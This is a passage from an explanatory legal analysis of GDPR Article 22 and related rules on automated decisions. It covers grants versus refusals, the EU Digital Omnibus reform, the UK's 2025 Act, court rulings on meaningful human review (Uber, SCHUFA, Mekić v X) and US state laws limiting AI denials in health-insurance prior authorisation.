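The GDPR's predecessor, Directive 95/46/EC, did distinguish between granting and refusing a request. Article 15(2)(a) let software make decisions about entering into or performing a contract if the person's request "has been satisfied". Otherwise the organisation needed suitable measures to protect the person's interests, such as letting them put their point of view. A bank could therefore use software to approve a loan application without such safeguards, but needed them to refuse one.

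Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, in the version that took effect in May 2018, makes a similar distinction for insurance. An insurer may let software decide a claim if the decision grants the claimant's request. Software may also apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but if the insurer then refuses part of the claim, it must offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision, and tell the claimant about these rights no later than when it announces the refusal. Section 37 also allows such decisions to use health data, which Article 22 would otherwise often prevent.

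The German rule is useful because the GDPR's contract exception covers only contracts with the person concerned. If a motorist hits Ruth's van, she claims against his insurer, but she has no contract with it. Section 37 lets that insurer's software pay her at once. Some US health insurance laws similarly let software approve treatment but allow only a clinician to refuse it.

Both rules rest on the sensible idea that people rarely need protection from getting what they asked for. But the motorist may believe that Ruth caused the accident, and he could lose his no-claims discount if the insurer pays her automatically. The condition in section 37 concerns only whether the claimant's request succeeded, so the motorist would have to raise his objection with the insurer separately.

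Neither rule fits a false grant to an impostor. The directive required that the person concerned had made the request, and section 37 also refers to that person's own request. If a stranger poses as Ruth and obtains something in her name, the organisation hasn't satisfied a request of hers, so the exemption shouldn't apply. But because the software misidentified the stranger as Ruth, the organisation would believe the exemption applied until somebody discovered the fraud.

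### Can Ruth contest a decision she never asked for?

Suppose a platform's recovery software sends a stranger a reset link for Ruth's account, as Meta's did for thousands of users' accounts in 2026. Article 22 doesn't require Ruth to have requested the decision. A ban, for example, can clearly fall under the article even though the user didn't request it.

The platform could reply that its software was assessing the stranger's claim, so the decision concerned him, and Ruth was harmed by it but not "subject to" it. Her argument seems better, because the software decided who would control her data when it let someone replace the password on her account. A court might still be reluctant to extend the article to every automated decision that harms a bystander.

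If the article applies, the platform would probably rely on the exception for contracts, since helping users back into their accounts is part of the service. A judge who looked only at this reset could find that giving Ruth's account to a stranger was not necessary to perform a contract with her, which would make the decision unlawful from the start. If the judge considered the whole recovery system instead, they might accept the exception and leave her with the three safeguards.

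At best, those safeguards would let her challenge the takeover after it had happened. Article 22 doesn't require the platform to notify her of an individual decision. The platform must publish general information about automated decisions, but she wouldn't learn from it that a stranger had just used the recovery form. Once she finds out and contests the reset, the platform may ask for more proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who she is. It may well have them, because the stranger has replaced her contact details.

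The GDPR's security rules suit Ruth's case better. Articles 5 and 32 require organisations to protect personal data from unauthorised access with measures appropriate to the risk, and to test those measures regularly. These duties apply equally when a fraudster deceives an employee, so she wouldn't have to show that the decision was solely automated or that she was subject to it.

Letting a stranger into her account is normally also a personal data breach. Under Article 33, the platform must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, Article 34 requires the platform to tell them without undue delay, which Article 22 does not. The platform can only do this once it has discovered the breach.

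Ruth can also claim compensation under Article 82 if an infringement of the GDPR harmed her. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation has to prove its security was adequate, although a breach alone doesn't prove it was inadequate. A platform that sent reset links to addresses not on the account would find it hard to prove that its security was adequate.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

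On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several EU data laws. Governments in the Council of the EU have since revised the Commission's version of Article 22. The UK passed its own replacement before the Commission's proposal.

| Version | Starting rule | Can a contract justify full automation if a person could have decided? |
|---|---|---|
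| GDPR today | A right not to be subject to these decisions, with three exceptions | Disputed |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Organisations may make them, but only in the same three cases | Yes |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Apparently the existing right again | Apparently yes |
| UK law, since February 2026 | Organisations may make them if they provide safeguards | Yes, with tighter limits for sensitive data |

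None of these versions treats a grant differently from a refusal.

The Commission's change to the starting rule, from a prohibition with three exceptions to a permission limited to the same three cases, allows the same decisions. Courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, so the wording could still influence judges in doubtful cases. The Court of Justice already treats the current article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and a text written as a permission would weaken the basis for that reading.

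The clause on contracts would probably matter more. Under the 2018 guidelines, full automation is unlikely to count as necessary if the organisation could use a less intrusive method that works as well. Their example is an employer with tens of thousands of applications, who may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 40 applications would find that hard to argue. Under the Commission's wording, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, a contract can justify an automated decision "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The small employer could then automate its rejections too, as long as the decision itself was necessary for entering into a contract.

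Supporters can find some basis for this in the current article, which requires the decision to be necessary for the contract but doesn't explicitly require automation to be. A bank can't lend without deciding whom to lend to. Supporters can also argue that a person could make almost any decision, so a strict reading would leave very little of the exception. But nearly every decision about a contract is necessary in this looser sense, so the word "necessary" would exclude hardly anything.

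The Commission's draft also contained a technical flaw. It moved the three exceptions from paragraph 2 to paragraph 1, but the safeguards in paragraph 3 still referred to exceptions in paragraph 2, which were no longer there. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), corrects the reference and keeps the rights to obtain human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision.

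### What governments changed

Data protection authorities responded first. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion raising serious concerns, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data.

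That definition also affects Article 22. *Beyond Simplification*, a paper by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, points out that the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions don't apply to information that no longer counts as personal data. A company could then avoid Article 22's restrictions without meeting any of the exceptions. Bans and loans usually involve a known customer, so the change would matter more for decisions about people the company recognises only by a code or a device. The Council kept the existing definition.

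The Council at first seemed ready to abandon the Commission's approach to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi interpreted the February text as removing the change to the article's structure and welcomed this. Cyprus, then chairing the Council's meetings, presented a further revision of the GDPR changes in late May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

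The June draft appears to keep the existing right and its exceptions and combine them with the Commission's looser rule on contracts. Its explanatory text confirms that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. This comparison seems to leave out having a person decide.

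EU ambassadors agreed the Council's final position on 21 October 2026. Reports on the last revisions mention trade secrets and obligations for small companies, and White's summary of the deal doesn't mention Article 22, so the June wording probably didn't change.

The Council also narrowed a proposed rule that could affect appeals. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests for access to personal data if the person had a purpose other than protecting their data. An organisation might then have been able to refuse a banned user who wanted her login records to prove that she was hacked. Under the June draft, the organisation would have to show that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation. Trying to recover an account wouldn't normally count as abusive.

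### Fewer breach reports

The bill would also change what regulators learn about false grants. Organisations would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The February draft appears to have restored the 72-hour limit, but the June draft set it at 96.

The Council says this reduces the burden on organisations while still giving authorities the information they need. Organisations would have to keep records of the smaller breaches and would still have to warn people at high risk. EDRi objects that fewer reports could delay the discovery of systemic problems.

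EDRi's objection is serious for account recovery. Because false grants produce few complaints, mandatory reports are one of the few ways a regulator learns about them. If a recovery tool let strangers into a handful of accounts each week and the company judged each case low risk, the authority might never see the pattern. Thousands of takeovers with access to private messages would probably still count as high risk, but most of the harm would already have happened by then.

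### The argument over simplification

Supporters say the Omnibus would make existing rules clearer and cheaper to follow. The Commission maintains that it doesn't intend to lower protection. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said the Council's version would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports. Some businesses think governments gave up too much. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's retreat on the GDPR a step in entirely the wrong direction.

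EDRi argues that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. It also expects the bill to benefit companies with large data operations more than the small firms it is meant to help. BEUC's *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, a statement by European consumer groups, warns that consumers would find it harder to challenge violations.

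EDRi's prediction about defaults seems plausible, because the new clause removes one of the main reasons to keep a person in the process. Its prediction about human intervention is less certain, since the duty to provide it would stay the same. Much would depend on whether companies hired more reviewers as they automated more decisions. Either way, the reform would shift more of the work to the people affected. Under a strict reading of the current article, the employer with 40 applicants must have someone consider each one before rejecting anyone. Under the new wording, a person would review only the applicants who complained, not those who assumed the software was right.

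### Parliament has no position yet

The Council and Parliament can start negotiating only once Parliament has adopted its position. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. In its *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy group noyb analyzes the amendments to assess which members want to strengthen privacy and which want to weaken it. By noyb's count, 248 amendments from the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, would weaken it.

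That party is also divided, and Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the disagreement led Parliament to pause its negotiations on the bill. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. EU leaders had wanted a deal on all such bills by the end of 2026. Ireland was to lead the talks for the Council, but its six-month presidency ends in December, so Lithuania will probably lead them instead.

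In November 2026, a large coalition of opponents asked lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, according to *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a statement by the French human rights league LDH. The 2018 version of Article 22 continues to apply until the two institutions agree on a new text and that text takes effect.

### The UK has already changed its rule

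The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

An organisation in the UK no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most of these decisions. It needs a lawful reason to process the data, as it does for any use of personal data, and it must provide safeguards, which include giving people information about the decision, letting them make representations and contest the outcome, and providing human intervention on request. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

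Decisions authorised by law no longer have weaker guaranteed safeguards, so someone dealing with a UK public authority may be better protected in this respect than before. But a person refused by software generally can't object that a human should have made the original decision. She can only challenge the decision after it is made.

The duty to provide information could help Ruth if she lived in Leeds and a platform's software gave her account to a stranger. It applies to significant decisions taken in relation to a person, whether or not that person requested them. If the reset counts as a decision in relation to her, the platform has to tell her about it. The Act doesn't make clear whether the reset counts, and a notice sent to the stranger's new email address wouldn't reach her.

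## Court rulings on when a human decision is real

Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software decides. Since 2023, judges in Amsterdam and at the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have considered how much that employee must do. Drivers, two people who had been credit-scored and a user of X brought the main cases.

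### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

Uber used software to look for signs of fraud by its drivers. Uber said that a specialised team then investigated each alert, and that it closed an account only if two members of the team agreed. WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021* reports that four drivers who had lost their accounts this way went to court. The law firm De Clercq reports that the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description as proof of "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

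On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about the same team. WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains that Uber had accused the drivers of fraud and cut off their work without anyone contacting them or hearing their side. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the court found no proof that their involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act". It had seen no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

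The district court had relied on Uber's description of the process, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what the staff did. The appeal court's approach is better, because only Uber has the team's records and a driver can't prove that nobody read his file. Approval by two employees also means little if both see only the same alert. The ruling probably doesn't require a conversation in every case, because documents can sometimes settle the question. But a driver may have an innocent explanation that the software can't detect, such as a faulty phone that reported the wrong location.

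The court ordered Uber to disclose the personal data behind the deactivations so that the drivers could check it. The ruling didn't give them their accounts back, because they had asked for information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

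WageIndicator also summarises a linked case in which drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about its "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the way it allocated rides. The three linked rulings went largely in the drivers' favour (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*).

### SCHUFA: a score that settles the loan

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A SCHUFA score led a lender to refuse credit to a person known in the case as OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

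According to National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decision because any harm came from the lender's independent choice. If the CJEU had agreed, OQ would have had trouble getting an explanation from anyone, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU gave this gap in protection as a reason to interpret "decision" broadly.

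According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the open question was whether the score was a decision, since nobody disputed that software produced it or that Article 22 can cover a refusal of credit. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders refused credit in almost every case when the score was low. It ruled that a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the law firm Michalsons, OQ's case then returned to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

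A bank can therefore employ a loan officer with full authority and still have the software make the decision, if the officer relies strongly on its score. The CJEU set no percentage for strong reliance, so what counts is open to dispute. An officer who reads every file carefully might still agree with an accurate score 95% of the time. A fairer test than the agreement rate would be whether the officer ever departed from the score when other evidence contradicted it.

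The ruling may also affect refusals more than grants. Suppose a bank rejects every applicant with a low score but sends everyone with a high score to an officer who checks their income and debts. The score would then be decisive for the first group but only one piece of evidence for the second. Article 22 would therefore cover SCHUFA's low scores but perhaps not its high ones, even though the same formula produced both.

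### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: an explanation someone can use

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Someone in her position can't tell whether the agency used the wrong data, the operator misread the result, or some other factor counted against her.

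An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", as SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports. The parties still disagreed about what information the agency had to give her, and a court in Vienna referred the question to the CJEU.

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the explanation of an automated credit assessment must let the person assessed understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because few people could understand it. One acceptable method is to say how much different data would have changed the result. For example, if Ruth's bank told her that it would have approved her loan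 had she missed one payment instead of two, she would know to send proof that she was in hospital when the second was due.

The credit scoring agency doesn't have to publish its algorithm. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that if the agency claims part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interests against those of the person it scored.

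This ruling is about explanations, but it also affects how much a human reviewer can do. Jasmine Ault had to appeal without knowing which rule Meta thought she had broken, so even a careful reviewer would have had little to check.

### Danny Mekić and the restriction nobody mentioned

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, shared a news article on X about criticism of an EU plan to combat child abuse material. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post and hid his account from search results, a practice known as shadowbanning. He learned of this from other users who couldn't find him. X lifted the restriction five days later, after a further review found it unjustified. It didn't notify him when it imposed the restriction or when it lifted it.

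Mekić brought two cases without a lawyer, and the Amsterdam District Court decided them on consecutive days in July 2024. In the GDPR case, X argued that the restriction was not automated because people had set the software's parameters. The court rejected this argument (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). The UK regulator similarly does not count design work as human involvement. In the court's view, human intervention requires a person to review the restriction itself. That person must have the authority to check and change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

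The court also found that five days of reduced visibility affected Mekić significantly, because he used the account to promote himself professionally. It added that a report to NCMEC, the US organisation that combats child abuse, could have led to a criminal complaint and kept him out of the United States. X denied making such a report, and the court found no evidence of one, so it was weighing a possible consequence. This generous reading of "significant" could bring many temporary restrictions under Article 22.

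The judge didn't object to X restricting the account while it investigated. He faulted X for not telling Mekić at the time, when he could have contested the restriction, and for answering his later questions with references to its privacy policy. The court gave X a month to provide the missing information, including the factors behind the decision, and set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

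The DSA case used the EU's simplified procedure for small claims. X said it had sent Mekić three messages about the restriction. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that the first was a standard reply, the second was far too general and may never have arrived, and the third left out how to appeal. X had therefore broken Article 17, which requires a clear statement of reasons. The judge still refused to formally declare the breach, because Mekić now knew why X had restricted him and had claimed no harm from the missing reasons.

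Mekić did win on Article 12 of the DSA, the right to contact a platform without relying only on automated tools. X had shown little more than an email address and a standard reply, and it pointed to the enormous size of its platform. The judge answered that the DSA requires all reasonable efforts to provide enough staff and money for prompt contact, and that X hadn't explained what efforts it had made. The court ordered X to give Mekić a proper contact point, with penalties of up to €100,000 if it didn't. He also received $1.87 of his subscription fee because X had broken its contract.

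The two laws helped Mekić in different ways. Under the GDPR, the court examined whether a person had made the decision, and under the DSA, it examined whether X had explained the decision and given him a way to reach someone. He brought no claim under Article 20 of the DSA, so neither ruling settles whether a platform's staff must review every complaint.

A court in Ghent reached a similar result against Meta over another hidden restriction. The court found that Meta had broken the GDPR by not disclosing that it used automated decisions, how they worked or what consequences they could have, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

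### What X could still keep secret

After the GDPR ruling, X gave Mekić notes from Guano, its internal log of actions taken on an account, but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of the redactions, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X had described general risks without showing how revealing these labels to Mekić would help anyone evade its systems.

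X could withhold employees' names, which Mekić had said he didn't need. It could also give only the day of each automated action, because people running bots could use the exact times to learn how quickly its systems react.

Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that the ruling decided one case on its facts under the existing right of access and didn't reinterpret that right (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). Even so, other users can now cite the ruling as a detailed example when a platform claims its moderation notes are secret.

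### A clerk signs off Ruth's appeal

Suppose a platform bans Ruth because its software flags her pottery shop as a scam. She appeals and attaches supplier invoices. The software processes the appeal, recommends rejecting it and sends a one-paragraph summary to a clerk. He handles 200 appeals a day, which gives him less than two and a half minutes for each. He can press "approve" or "override". Last month he approved 3,990 of the software's 4,000 recommended rejections.

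| Test | Where it comes from | Ruth's clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | Mekić | Probably passes, if he can override without a manager's permission |
| All the relevant information | Mekić | Fails, because he sees a summary and not the invoices |
| Actual influence on the outcome | Uber and SCHUFA | Doubtful, because he changed 10 decisions in 4,000 |

The clerk's lack of information is enough for him to fail the Mekić test. As for his influence, the platform could argue that he rarely overrides the software because it is rarely wrong. To support this, it could have an experienced reviewer examine a random sample of the 3,990 files in full. The clerk's approval would mean little if the reviewer found mistakes in 300 of every 1,000 files, but his record would look reasonable if there were only two. Even then, Ruth could object that he never saw her invoices.

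As Uber found, adding a second clerk who sees the same summary wouldn't help much. It would help more to let the first clerk open the invoices, ask Ruth a question and record why he agreed or disagreed with the software, which could still prepare the file and suggest an answer.

If a court decided that the clerk's approval was symbolic, the rejection would be solely automated. The platform couldn't count his approval as the human intervention that Article 22 guarantees to people banned by software under the contract exception. Ruth would need evidence, and the platform holds most of it. She could ask for the notes on her account, as Mekić did. The Court of Appeal let X hide the exact times of automated actions, but a clerk's approval isn't automated, so the platform might have to reveal that he had her file open for eight seconds.

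### Must a person look before the account is closed?

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Articles 22 and 13. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the regulator said that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

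In the 2023 case, Uber could point to a team in Kraków, but here the regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, its French counterpart. Uber disputes part of this, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters reporting republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It plans to appeal, so judges may still rule on the question.

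Verdier's position is stricter than the Mekić ruling, which accepted that X could restrict an account first and investigate afterwards. The difference may partly be because a suspended driver can't earn anything through the app. But waiting for a reviewer could be dangerous if someone has stolen a driver's account and is picking up passengers with it. An immediate block followed by a prompt human review would deal with that danger, and it resembles the process the Court of Appeal looked for in 2023 and couldn't find. Low ratings build up over many trips, so Uber could easily have had someone review them before suspending a driver.

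### None of the claimants was challenging a grant

OQ, CK, Mekić and the drivers had all lost or failed to get something, so the courts had little reason to discuss automated approvals. Ride allocation comes closest to raising the issue, because software that gives a trip to one driver withholds it from the others. A class action pending in the Netherlands, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation violate Article 22, but these drivers are also complaining about what they didn't receive.

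The tests would also work for decisions to grant access. If a clerk had approved each Instagram password reset in 2026 without seeing which email address was on the account, he would have had the authority to refuse a stranger's request but not the information to recognize one. A court could reasonably call his approval symbolic.

The SCHUFA ruling may also help Ruth answer the objection that a stranger's password reset concerned only him. OQ had asked a lender for credit, not SCHUFA for a score, but the CJEU still treated the score as a decision about OQ. Ruth could argue that the reset was similarly a decision about her. The analogy is imperfect, because SCHUFA was trying to assess OQ, whereas the recovery software treated a stranger's request as Ruth's.

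Explaining a rejection is riskier in account recovery than in lending. If a platform says that an unfamiliar phone counted against a request, the real owner can look for their old phone, but a thief also learns what to fake next. The 2026 ruling on X's timestamps suggests that a court would let a platform withhold such a detail if the platform could show specifically how an attacker would use it.

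## US health insurance: AI may approve, a clinician must refuse

US health insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorisation. Software now handles much of this work. A growing number of states let it approve requests but require a qualified clinician to make or review any refusal on medical grounds, which is the reverse of asymmetric automation.

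### Asking before treatment

Suppose Ruth has back pain and her doctor recommends a steroid injection into her spine. Before treatment, the doctor asks Ruth's insurer for prior authorisation, and the insurer checks whether her plan covers the injection and whether she medically needs it. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a guide from a health policy research organisation, distinguishes this from claims review, in which the insurer decides after treatment how much to pay. Ruth may face a bill if the insurer refuses a claim for an injection she has already had, but she may never get the injection if it refuses prior authorisation.

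KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states in which 84% used AI or machine learning for some part of their work. According to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, roughly three in four plans report using AI to approve requests, while about 8–12% report using it to support denials.

These figures are shares of insurers, so they don't show how many requests software decides. An insurer that automates approval of a single type of scan could count the same as one that automates nearly everything. Insurers also have a reason to understate their use of AI for denials, because it is unpopular and in some states illegal.

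### California's SB 1120

California's law took effect in January 2025 (Becker's, *States consider crackdowns on AI in prior authorization*, 2025). Under the law, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may make those decisions. The clinician must consider the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and doctor's recommendation.

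If Ruth's insurer uses software to assess her request, the software must use her own history and circumstances, not only data about groups of patients. The insurer has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, or at most 72 hours if waiting would seriously endanger her health. If it refuses, it must explain the criteria and clinical reasons to her in writing, tell her how to file a grievance, and give her doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. Jasmine Ault had none of these protections when Meta rejected her appeal.

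An insurer can most likely let software approve Ruth's injection by itself, although one sentence in the law makes this less clear. That sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and approving the injection arguably involves deciding that Ruth needs it. But the same sentence refers back to a subdivision that restricts only who may deny or modify a request, and another subdivision lets the insurer's ordinary staff approve one. The ban on software likewise covers denying, delaying and modifying requests, but not approving them.

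The law offers some protection against mistaken approvals. Insurers must periodically review their software's accuracy and ensure that it doesn't "directly or indirectly cause harm" to patients. A tool that approved dangerous operations could break the rule against harm even if it never refused anyone.

The restriction on refusals covers only decisions based on medical necessity. Software could still refuse Ruth's request on the grounds that her plan excludes this type of injection. KFF notes that almost all the state laws share this focus on medical necessity. Some refusals based on plan exclusions are simple to check, but software can misread both policies and medical records.

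The state can penalise an insurer for each failure to comply. The money goes to a state fund, so a penalty would not pay for Ruth's treatment.

### Iowa, Utah and Medicare Advantage

Other rules follow the same general design but differ in how much they require of the clinician. The federal rule on the use of AI by Medicare Advantage plans took effect in January 2024, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). These plans are private alternatives to the traditional version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

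| Rule | What software may do | What a refusal on medical grounds requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Assess requests and, most likely, approve them | A competent clinician who considers the patient's own case | January 2025 |
| Iowa, House File 2635 | Carry out the initial review | More than AI alone, and from 2027 a signed decision by a clinician in a similar field | July 2026 and January 2027 |
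| Utah, Senate Bill 319 | Assist with reviews, if the insurer discloses it | A person's independent medical judgment | January 2027 |
| Medicare Advantage | Assist with decisions, if it considers individual circumstances | Review by a health care professional | January 2024 |

Iowa's law takes effect in two stages. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as its effective date, but the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* applies the strictest requirements only to requests made from 1 January 2027. Until then, the law only forbids using AI as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on medical grounds. An insurer might argue that an employee who agreed with the software's recommendation had supplied a second basis.

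From January, the clinician who refuses a request in Iowa must sign a statement of the specific reasons. If a doctor made the request, the reviewer must be a doctor in the same or a similar specialty. Ruth's doctor can ask for a conversation with such a reviewer within seven business days. If Ruth appeals, someone who took no part in the refusal must decide the appeal, which reduces the risk that the second decision simply repeats the first.

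Utah's rules focus on how the reviewer reaches a decision. According to National Law Review, the reviewer may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include AI. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes the required judgment as separate from the AI's recommendation and "not dictated by" it. Utah also requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the state, doctors and patients.

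Texas goes further than all of these. Its law bars an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly", as the AMA, the main US doctors' association, points out. Under a strict reading, an insurer could not even show its reviewer an automated recommendation to refuse. Software may still help with administration and fraud detection.

### How many states, and who is left out

Counts of these laws differ. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists 13 states, seven of which passed their laws in 2026. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that KFF counted nine in April, including Indiana, which RISE leaves out, so the two lists together name 14 states. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah do not take effect until January 2027.

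The total also depends on which laws are counted. Illinois already required a clinician for medical refusals before it passed its 2026 law. According to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), the new law concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. From 2028, software may flag a bill for downcoding, but a person must make or review the decision.

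The new laws still don't protect many patients in these states. Large employers often pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. The federal law ERISA exempts such plans from most state insurance rules, and KFF reports that they cover most workers insured through a private employer. If Ruth's employer in California has such a plan, SB 1120 probably doesn't apply to her. She would still have a federal right to a "full and fair" review, but the government hasn't explained what that means when software is involved. Monahan (2026) adds in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that ERISA is notorious for offering patients weak remedies.

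President Trump has also tried to restrict state AI laws. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and his administration later asked Congress to override those it considers "cumbersome". Supporters argue that 50 sets of rules slow down American companies. Similarly, an insurer trade group told KFF Health News, for *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, that conflicting rules take time away from getting patients care.

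The threat has had little effect on the insurance laws so far. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress, which has twice declined to use it here. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the Commerce Department had not published its list of objectionable state laws by mid-2026, though it was due in March. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that there was still no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI in November.

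### 1.2 seconds per refusal

The best-known evidence for these laws comes from a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna. According to a brief by the Minnesota Medical Association, court records indicate that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in batches over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, the equivalent of roughly 45 doctors working full time for the two months.

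The case is still in progress. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", and a spokesperson said the company's process for denying claims "is not powered by AI". These statements could be true if Cigna's software only compares a diagnosis with a list of approved treatments. The distinction between AI and simpler software wouldn't matter in California, because SB 1120 covers any "algorithm, or other software tool". Iowa's ban refers only to AI-based systems, so an insurer there could benefit from arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI.

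If the allegations are correct, doctors signed off on all 300,000 refusals, so a doctor's sign-off may offer patients little protection. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state laws he had seen require a human to sign off on the AI's decision but don't specify how much review is enough. He expects people to become lazy over time and accept whatever the computer suggests.

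His criticism applies more to a law that requires only a signature than to California's. Nobody can consider a patient's history and her doctor's recommendation in 1.2 seconds, so an insurer working at that speed would violate SB 1120. But a reviewer who spent 40 seconds on each case would be harder to challenge, because the law sets no minimum time. The Amsterdam court that examined Uber's fraud team asked for evidence of what the staff did. A state regulator could do the same by requesting the times at which reviewers opened and closed each file.

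National Law Review reports that a new law in Washington state requires insurers to tell the state each year what percentage of their prior authorisation denials AI helped to make. The regulator could use a high percentage to decide which insurers to examine, though it wouldn't prove that their reviewers were careless.

### Few patients appeal, and most who do win

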